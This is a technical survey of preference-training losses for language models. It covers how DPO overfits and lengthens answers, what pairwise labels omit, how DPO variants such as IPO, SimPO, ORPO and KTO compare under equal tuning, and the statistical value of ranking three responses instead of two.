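Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher score than the one it beats. DPO's ideal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Azar and colleagues made this argument against DPO, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates it.

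A formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, shows how abrupt the change is. If a share α of raters prefer the winner, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser by (α / (1 − α)) to the power 1/β:

| Share of raters who prefer the winner | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.5 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.1 |
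|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75% | 9 | 59,000 |
| 90% | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict, so every pair appears to belong in the bottom row. They distinguish this from true unanimity because one label is a poor estimate of what many people would say. The proper remedy is to collect more labels, since DPO otherwise treats a single opinion as a certainty.

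Azar and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting in a small synthetic problem, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that their loss, IPO, avoided it. IPO still trains on pairs but aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. In an ordinary DPO run, the gradient weight shrinks to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Training usually stops long before the model reaches the ideal solution, so the practical concern is how the model changes during training.

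Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 549 pairs about company filings. Most pairs contrasted a detailed analysis with a shorter version stripped of its numbers and dates. The loss was DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token, plus a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred response. The margin reached about 7 at β = 0.5, so the rejected responses' probability per token had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million. More than 96% of the margin came from this fall, while the preferred responses stayed close to their reference probabilities.

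Across eight random seeds, accuracy changed by very different amounts on three tasks:

| Task | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | −0.55 |
| Writing a structured call to a software tool | −3.52 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | −30 |

Stopping displacement was therefore not enough to protect the model, but the results don't show that large margins caused the damage. Most of the damage to the sorting task occurred while the margin was between 1 and 3, well before its peak. The size of the margin is also uncertain, because it was about 7 in the compressed form of the model used for training and about 3 when Yuan measured it on the uncompressed model. The study has no run without the fine-tuning term, so that term may have contributed to the damage. Yuan suggests that the sorting task may have suffered because it requires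 a bare label, which is very unlike the long answers in the training pairs.

In Xu and colleagues' example, probability moved to a third response that nobody had judged. A bounded margin does not prevent this. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that it can also happen under IPO, which fixes the ratio of the two labelled responses' probabilities but not their sum.

### Answers get longer

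People and LLM judges often prefer longer answers, and preference training amplifies this. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examined versions of Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO on two datasets. Preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β led to longer answers.

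A small bias in the labels seems too weak to explain a doubling, so Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policy generated. DPO's implicit reward therefore becomes unreliable on new text, just as a separate reward model does in RLHF. Long answers are a problem of preference training in general, and pairs are not the only cause.

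*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that part of the problem lies in the loss itself, because the way DPO uses the probabilities of whole responses makes it sensitive to length. It offers a modified version that shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving results. SimPO, another variant, uses average log-probability per token. Yuan also averaged per token, because the preferred response was about twice as long in most of the pairs and a model could otherwise have told the two responses apart by length alone.

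Park and colleagues' remedy adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin, where |y| is a response's length in tokens. If α is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer, the margin starts at 0.5 instead of 0. The gradient weight then starts at 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the pair has less influence. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.62.

At the same β, this correction shortened answers without a statistically significant change in how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's answers. Corrected models with a small β wrote answers as long as those from models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the correction may help more than the comparison at the same β suggests.

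The researchers also tracked a dialogue training run over two passes through the data. Standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. After that, length and divergence from the reference kept growing but the win rate did not. The corrected run improved steadily and finished ahead, with answers almost half as long. Early stopping in DPO may therefore sometimes select a model that has learnt little beyond writing longer answers. Park and colleagues tested only one model size, so the effect may differ in larger models.

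Length also complicates filtering by CHES score as a remedy for displacement. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected response, while pairs with low scores tend to have a longer preferred one. Filtering out pairs with high raw scores would therefore favour pairs whose preferred response is longer, so they adjusted the score for length.

### What a pair leaves out

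In the vitamin D example, LLaMA2's answer beats Falcon's by a wide margin and UltraLM's by very little, but both comparisons get the same label as training pairs. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair as a target that assigns 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. This target discards the strength of the preference and cannot show that two answers are equally good. The loss also ignores every other answer to the prompt, including good ones. If judges score honesty and helpfulness separately and the scores conflict, a single label hides the conflict.

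Methods that use pairs can recover some of this information. Liu and colleagues describe ODPO, which requires a larger margin when the preferred response is much better. The worked pair has a margin of 0.3, so an offset of 0.5 would raise its loss from 0.554 to 0.798 and make the training step stronger. Other variants add ties to the Bradley–Terry model. Besides the winner and loser, both approaches need data such as numerical scores or tie labels. UltraFeedback has scores, but many human preference datasets do not.

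Pooling labels from different people loses information that no offset can restore. Suppose that 90% of users prefer answer A to B by a score gap of 1, while the other 10% prefer B by a gap of 20. A wins about 66% of comparisons, the same rate as if everyone preferred it by 0.65, even though B has the higher average score among these users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that one cannot in general determine from pairwise labels which answer has the higher average reward unless the data also identify the annotators.

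Models often fail to learn even the one fact that a pair does record. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They did this for models that developers had already trained with DPO or RLHF, using comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset with several raters per pair:

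| Model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy using average probability per token | Ideal accuracy (median over values of β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The values in the first column are below 50% partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probabilities. Averaging per token removes most of this length effect, but the models still do only slightly better than chance. The last column gives accuracy without per-token averaging, calculated with the formula for perfect training, in which near-unanimous labels can overturn almost any initial ranking.

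Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. When held-out loss was lowest in the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that began in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

The cause is the starting gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, as in Yang and colleagues' example. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the preferred response's by c, training reverses their order only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected response is 50 tokens shorter. Then c is about 35, and with β = 0.1 the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.03. Chen and colleagues recommend better reference models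 and newly generated responses, both of which are compatible with training on pairs.

The models may still have improved despite these figures. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the policy had moved far from its reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A model can be good at ranking two fixed texts without writing better ones, and Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

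*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what a low DPO loss guarantees about accuracy, defined as how often training moves the odds towards the preferred response, compared with the reference model. If the average loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, this accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of its maximum. The guarantee covers only the direction of change, not the final order of the two responses, their absolute probabilities, or the quality of what the model writes.

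### What a third response could address

A third response mainly helps by supplying information that a pair leaves out. Ranking A above B and B above C gives three comparisons instead of one and shows where B stands. Comparing three responses can also reveal preferences that no set of scores explains, such as circular ones. Wills and colleagues show that a departure from the Bradley–Terry model becomes visible only across three responses. But a loss that gives each response a single score still cannot represent preferences that no set of scores explains. A plain ranking of three also omits ties and the size of each gap, just as a pair does.

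How much a third response helps with displacement depends on how it enters the loss. The Plackett–Luce version of DPO uses only differences between implicit rewards, so all three log-probabilities can fall by 10 without changing the loss. Training the model to imitate the best response, as TPO does, directly raises that response's probability. A pairwise method can do the same with its preferred response, so the third response helps only if it is a better example to imitate.

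Adding a third response would not limit the margins, because if the responses are always ranked in the same order, the loss still falls as the margins grow. It also would not stop answers from growing longer if the best of the three is usually the longest. Fixing either problem requires a change to the loss or the labels, which is equally possible with two responses.

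## DPO variants under equal tuning

Researchers who train on triples usually compare their method with DPO and a few of its variants, most of which use the same pairs as DPO and change one part of its loss. The earlier worked pair, with log-probabilities of −40 and −45 under the policy and −42 and −44 under the reference model, shows how the variants differ. Suppose both responses are 50 tokens long.

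### What each variant changes

Write h for the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities:

h = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here h is 2 − (−1) = 3. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared distance from a finite target instead:

(h − 1/(2β))²

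With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. The loss is 4 in the example, 0 when h reaches 5, and 9 if training overshoots to 8.

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) also has a stopping point, but it doesn't pull the policy back. Liu and colleagues give its loss as

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y* | x)

The first part is a hinge loss. It falls linearly until the preferred response's log-probability is δ above the rejected one's, then stays at zero. The gap in the example is 5, so with δ = 1 this part is zero. The second part trains the model to imitate y*, which is either a good answer from the fine-tuning data or the top-ranked response from the fine-tuned model. SLiC-HF can therefore already use three responses to a prompt, two to compare and one to imitate.

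CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) drops the reference model and, as *InSPO* (2025) describes it, treats a response's likelihood as its reward. It also imitates the preferred response:

−log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_w | x)

TPO's loss is close to this one, but the response it imitates is a separate gold response.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model either. It averages log-probabilities per token and subtracts a fixed margin γ:

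−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

The averages in the example are −0.8 and −0.9. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the value inside σ is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the loss is 1.17, so the pair still produces a large update even though the policy already ranks it correctly. The loss keeps falling after the margin passes γ, whereas IPO's loss rises once the margin passes its target.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only single responses labelled good or bad. If r is the log ratio log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the loss for one response is

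- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for a good response
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for a bad one

The baseline z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference overall, and the weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. To use a preference pair, developers label the winner good and the loser bad. With z = 1 and both weights at 1, the two losses in the example are 0.475 and 0.450. The training step treats z as a constant, although z depends on the policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO therefore does not directly optimise its stated loss, which could affect convergence.

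ORPO works with odds, the probability of a response divided by the probability of not producing it. It joins the comparison to the fine-tuning loss:

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log [p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w))] − log [p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l))] )

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If p were the probability of the whole response, say e⁻⁴⁰, the odds would be practically identical to it. In the example, p is 0.449 for the preferred response and 0.407 for the rejected one. The difference in log odds is 0.175, which gives a preference loss of 0.61 on top of a fine-tuning loss of 0.80.

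ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) uses the same odds but scores each response separately. Its preference term simplifies to −log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l)), which equals 1.32 in the example.

| Method | Reference model in the loss | Preference pairs | Separate fine-tuning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KTO | Yes | No, single labelled responses | Usually |
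| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | Yes |
| CPO | No | Yes | Usually |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| ORPO | No | Yes | No |
| ASFT | No | Yes, though the loss never compares the two | No |

### Giving one-stage methods a fine-tuning stage

The last column makes these methods hard to compare. To address this, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained eight methods in the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by offline training on pairs. For ORPO and ASFT, they removed the imitation term from the loss because supervised fine-tuning now served that purpose. They also added a β that multiplies the log odds, because the original versions had no equivalent of DPO's β.

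They first measured what the extra stage does, using Llama 3.1 8B. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so the two-stage runs had no additional source of data. One-stage runs could take two passes through the data to keep the training budgets similar. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
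| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after fine-tuning, imitation term kept | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after fine-tuning, imitation term removed | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT in one stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after fine-tuning, imitation term kept | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after fine-tuning, imitation term removed | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO scored nearly nine points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 when trained in one stage. It scored slightly above DPO when a separate fine-tuning stage came first and the imitation term was removed from the loss. Adding the fine-tuning stage but keeping the imitation term did not improve ORPO's score.

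The best weight λ on the preference term was 1.0, the largest value tested, which suggests that the imitation term was too strong. A larger λ might have closed part of the gap, so the result doesn't prove that one-stage training is inherently worse. CPO and TPO have a similar imitation term, whose weight also needs careful tuning.

*SimPO* (2024) reports that ORPO did better from a fine-tuned checkpoint than from a base model, whereas the table shows a small drop in performance when the imitation term is kept. The difference may arise because a checkpoint trained on other data can add knowledge that the pairs lack. Gorbatovski and colleagues left a second dataset out of this experiment for that reason.

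Tuning β helped both methods further. With the 8B model on AlpacaEval 2, ORPO gained 3.5 points over its score at β = 1, and ASFT gained 8.3. On Reddit summaries, where GPT-4o compared a 3B model's output with reference summaries, ORPO gained 7.0 points, and ASFT, which would have looked almost useless for summarisation at β = 1, gained 43.4.

The amount of fine-tuning data mattered less than expected. The researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on different fractions of UltraChat (about 208,000 conversations), from 1% to 100%, and then ran every method from each checkpoint. With about 10% of the data, all methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers reused the settings that had worked best with all the data, so the results for the smallest subsets may be too low.

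### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their loss depends on the difference between two scores. ASFT is pointwise, meaning it pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down without comparing them. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested three more methods they class as pointwise: Cal-DPO, NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and APO-Zero, a version of anchored preference optimisation. All three use DPO's log ratio as the score.

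For the main comparison they fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Most methods got at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 10.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard after fine-tuning, were these:

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of three best settings | Arena-Hard | Best β |
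|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

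The four pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO scores highest at its best setting but lowest when averaged over its three best settings, so the order among the four means little. The average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is larger, at 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard.

There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and no other division gave a gap this large in favour of one group. The p-value is therefore 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. Mistral 7B showed the same separation on both benchmarks.

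Other tasks separated the methods less. With Llama 3.2 3B, the best AlpacaEval 2 scores all fell between 10.3 and 11.4. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models and had answer keys. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 29.7% for pairwise methods and 28.8% for pointwise ones. At 14 billion, the averages were 32.3% and 30.8%. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one at the larger size, but SimPO, which is pairwise, led the pointwise Cal-DPO by only half a point and trailed DPO, also pairwise, by 1.3 points. Whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise is therefore less predictive of results in mathematics than on the chat benchmarks.

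Two further experiments compared pairwise and pointwise losses while keeping the scoring formula the same. With a formula taken from another method, AlphaPO, the 14B model scored 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. A formula based on a different divergence gave 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

Their explanation is that a pairwise loss doesn't change when both scores for a prompt rise or fall together, while a pointwise loss usually does, and so pushes the model to correct the overall level of the scores as well as their order. If model capacity is limited, that correction may compete with learning to rank the harder pairs. In a toy experiment with a very small network, the two types of loss did equally well when prompts did not differ in level. When the researchers added such differences, pointwise losses did worse with three hidden units but matched pairwise losses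 with more than four.

This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for language models. It also contrasts with the work on displacement, because pointwise losses produced worse models here even though they directly penalise a fall in the preferred response's probability. After tuning, Cal-DPO trails DPO by less than four points on AlpacaEval 2, so its much larger deficit in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* may have been largely due to its settings.

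The tuning was not perfectly equal. The 8B runs used only one learning rate for SimPO, and the Llama tests left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are also the best scores from each search, which favours a method with more hyperparameter settings or more variable results. Averaging over three settings reduces this problem, and the gap between the two groups remains.

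### SimPO's changing rank

Older rankings of these methods are mostly outdated. In 2024 *SimPO* reported the best overall performance across all its benchmarks and training set-ups. Under the common protocol, SimPO still leads on Arena-Hard for the 8B model but has no general advantage over DPO.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned SimPO separately, searching over four learning rates, four combinations of β and γ, and two dataset sizes. Both methods started from the same 8B fine-tuned model and used the same preference data. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4. The gaps were larger on some individual benchmarks, with DPO ahead by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO ahead by 1.6 on HumanEval, a programming test.

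An earlier test for *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open models, also compared DPO and SimPO, training both from the same checkpoint on UltraFeedback. Neither improved on the checkpoint overall. DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token did improve on it, which suggests that averaging may be useful without SimPO's other changes.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found a much larger deficit for SimPO. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics using DPO and 19 alternatives, with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K and SimPO averaged 38.2%. No alternative was significantly better than DPO.

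The study used the same codebase, data and settings (β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three passes) for every method. These are poor settings for SimPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) warns that SimPO's performance collapses with β = 0.1 and three passes, and used β = 2.5 and one pass instead. Li's result is therefore better evidence about those settings than about SimPO in general.

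These results aren't evidence that all the variants are equal. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold that Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so five seeds were too few to detect modest gains reliably. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.4% in a related experiment at the same size, so ORPO's imitation term could plausibly explain its lead.

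At 7 billion parameters the order reversed. SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4%, KTO 80.2% and fine-tuning 76.4%. Li attributes the reversal to model size, though the 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. He tested LoRA's effect on a 3B model and found little difference, but most of that model's answers failed for formatting reasons, so the test is weak evidence. Because he didn't tune the methods separately, the reversal could also mean that one fixed setting suits different losses at different sizes.

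### Tuning and starting points can outweigh the loss

Comparing DPO variants at identical settings is often unfair, because β has a different role in each loss. On the same 8B model and pairs, the best β was 0.0003 for Cal-DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, more than 3,000 times as large. Even for DPO, the best value in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.003 for the 8B chat model to 0.1 for the 7B mathematics model.

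Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and β. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and rated the results on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. For the 4B model, the best setting was 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. Preference training gained 176 points over the fine-tuned checkpoint, but the worst settings left the model below it.

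The AlpacaEval 2 scores of 28.25 for ORPO and 26.82 for DPO differ by about 12 Elo points, while the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is about 47. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests, and a competent researcher would avoid the worst settings. Still, poorly chosen settings can lower DPO's performance by far more than the difference between DPO and ORPO.

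Good DPO settings also don't transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, so borrowing a published setting is risky even when the loss is the same. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations of learning rate and β on every model size, and the rankings for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three largest. When they replaced the preference dataset with UltraFeedback, the combination that had worked best for the 8B and 14B models became the worst of the nine.

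*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with a modified version, HyPO. The study trained both on UltraFeedback from the same Llama 3 checkpoint, using identical settings from an existing DPO recipe. This isolates the effect of the changed loss at those settings, but doesn't show which method is better when each uses its own best settings.

A search can also favour one method. The DPO search in *ξ-DPO* (2026) covered β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but not the best values Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B (0.003) and Mistral 7B (0.005). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of β for DPO on each model, but three values of β and five of γ for SimPO. If the researchers tried every combination, they tested 15 settings for SimPO at each learning rate and three for DPO.

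*Pre-DPO* (2025) tuned DPO and SimPO more evenly. It tried seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tested four learning rates with the two best settings.

The starting checkpoint can have an effect of similar size. Adding a separate fine-tuning stage and removing the imitation term raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.3 points, several times the spread among the tuned pairwise methods. In Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, more fine-tuning data before DPO also made a large difference to its GSM8K score. A paper that starts its new loss from a better checkpoint than the baseline's can report a large gain even if the loss contributes nothing.

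### What a fair test of triples requires

Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded methods that train on three ranked responses because they compared only methods that need no more than two responses per prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether a third response helps. A fair test based on their protocol would give every method the same starting model, prompts and number of updates, and tune each one separately.

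When the triple method has only one stage, as TPO does, it and DPO can both start from either a fine-tuned checkpoint or a base model. If they start from a base model, the DPO run should include fine-tuning on the same gold responses, and those updates count towards DPO's total.

The pairwise methods should be given the same three responses. Otherwise the triple method may win because its gold response is better than any response the other methods were trained on. One useful baseline is CPO with the gold response as the preferred one, because it imitates the same text but compares only two responses. Another is DPO on all three pairs from each triple, which uses the whole ranking without a new loss.

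Comparisons with the second baseline need to account for the number of updates. With batches of 64, one pass over 10,000 triples takes about 156 updates, while splitting them into 30,000 separate pairs takes about 469. Researchers can equalise these numbers by putting all three pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so that each update covers 64 prompts for both methods. Even then, the amount of computation may differ, because a triple contains 50% more text than a pair of responses of similar length.

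Tuning should cover the learning rate and β for every method, plus the weight of any imitation term. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range should be wider. Validation loss is a poor basis for choosing the final setting. In the Qwen3 experiments, choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average result about halfway between the best and worst available, and for the smallest model that setting was the worst on the chat benchmarks. The choice should be based on several benchmarks, with separate prompts for the final test.

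Tuning every method equally takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why many papers borrow their baseline settings. Short runs can reduce the compute needed. In the Qwen3 experiments, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Researchers could therefore drop weak settings early and use the saved compute to run the remaining ones with several random seeds. DPO's scores varied by more than two points between identical runs in Li's tests, so a lead of that size from one run per method would be weak evidence that a third response helps.

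## What statistical theory says a third response adds

In statistical theory, a ranking of three responses gives a model less than three times as much information as one pair, even though it contains three comparisons. It gives about two and a third times as much when the responses are equally good. Nearly all of the gain comes from the extra response, and very little from using a special ranking loss.

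### The ranking form of DPO

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. If three responses have scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability that a judge ranks them in that order is

P(y₁, then y₂, then y₃) = exp r₁ / (exp r₁ + exp r₂ + exp r₃) × exp r₂ / (exp r₂ + exp r₃)

The first factor is the chance of picking y₁ as the best of the three. The second is the Bradley–Terry probability that y₂ beats y₃. Adding the same constant to all three scores changes neither factor, so Z(x) cancels as it does for pairs. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the scores with the implicit rewards r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃. For three responses, the DPO loss becomes

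−log [exp r̂₁ / (exp r̂₁ + exp r̂₂ + exp r̂₃)] − log σ(r̂₂ − r̂₃)

Suppose the implicit rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 0.1, training has raised the log-probabilities of the first two responses by 10 and 5 and left the third unchanged. The two factors are 0.506 and 0.622, so the ranking has a probability of 0.315 and the loss is 1.154. At the start of training, all six orders are equally likely, so the loss is log 6, or 1.792.

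The alternative is to split the ranking into its three pairs and add up their ordinary DPO losses. The two pairs with a gap of 0.5 contribute 0.474 each and the pair with a gap of 1 contributes 0.313, for a total of 1.261. The two losses measure different things, so the higher total doesn't make this one worse. The pair sum treats the comparisons as independent, so it allows circular results, such as y₁ beating y₂, y₂ beating y₃ and y₃ beating y₁. In the example, these have a combined probability of 21%, although no ranking can produce them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, describes such splitting as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

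The losses also push the responses differently. In the table, a positive number pushes a response's log-probability up and a negative one pushes it down, before multiplication by β:

| Response | Ranking loss, start of training | Pair sum, start of training | Ranking loss, rewards 1, 0.5, 0 | Pair sum, rewards 1, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
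| Third | −0.83 | −1.00 | −0.56 | −0.65 |

In both situations the pair sum has no net effect on the middle response, because that response's win over the third cancels its defeat by the first. The ranking loss pushes the middle response up slightly. The pair sum also produces larger steps at the same learning rate, so comparing the two fairly requires tuning each separately.

### Why splitting a ranking still works

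If judges follow the Plackett–Luce model, counting overlapping comparisons as independent still leads to the right scores, because the chance that y₁ ranks above y₂ is the same whether or not a third response is present. In the example, y₁ is above y₂ in three of the six possible rankings. Their probabilities are 0.315, 0.191 and 0.116, which add up to 0.622, the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of 0.5.

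In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) proved that the pairwise model closest to the true ranking model has the same scores. They also explained intuitively that the split fit finds scores for which each item's expected rank equals its average observed rank. Overlap between the pairs doesn't bias those averages.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches for reward models, including the split version that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They assumed that the true reward is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and response, and that labellers choose exactly as the Plackett–Luce model predicts. In a language model, the features would be the output of the network without its last layer.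 These features stay fixed, and training adjusts only their weights.

Under these assumptions, both fits converge on the true weights. With n rankings of a fixed length, the error is at most of order √(d/n). The full ranking fit is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the truth. The theory is less clear for small samples, because the error bound for the ranking fit contains an extra factor of K², where K is the number of responses, and the bound for the split fit does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra factor to a loose proof, and their simulations agree with the asymptotic result. With three random features, between 10 and 500 rankings, and lists of four or nine responses, the ranking fit had the lower error as the data grew, and its lead was larger with nine responses.

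### The value of a third response, in comparisons

These results show which fit is better but not by how much. The calculation below uses standard formulas but is not a published result. It assumes that the three responses are equally good, so every order is equally likely.

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine unknown scores. If one kind of observation carries twice the information of another, half as many observations give the same precision. For a choice among options with probabilities pᵢ, the information matrix has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Only differences between scores matter, so every matrix here is a multiple of the centring matrix P, which subtracts the average of three scores from each of them. P has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere.

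- One pair, picked at random from the three responses, carries P/4 on average.
- In a full ranking, the choice of the best response carries P/3. The choice between the other two carries another P/4, because each pair is equally likely to be left over. The total is 7P/12.

A ranking is therefore worth (7/12) ÷ (1/4) = 7/3 independent comparisons. It is worth less than three because each comparison's result is partly predictable from the others. Once A has beaten B, for example, the chance that A also ranks above C is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Han and Xu's formula for the variance of a single score gives the same ratio, with information of 7/18 for a ranking and 1/6 for a random pair.

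Splitting the ranking into pairs keeps about 96% of its efficiency. The pair sum has curvature 3P/4, and its gradient entries of 1, 0 and −1 have covariance P. The usual variance formula for a fit with overlapping data then gives (4/3)² × P = 16P/9, which is equivalent to information of 9P/16. Dividing this by the full ranking's information, 7P/12, gives 27/28.

On these figures, 10,000 rankings are equivalent to about 23,300 independent comparisons when training uses the ranking loss, and about 22,500 when it uses the pair sum. About 94% of the gain over 10,000 single pairs comes from having the third response, and 6% from using the ranking loss instead of the pair sum. DPO on all three pairs should therefore be a strong baseline for any new loss that uses rankings of three.

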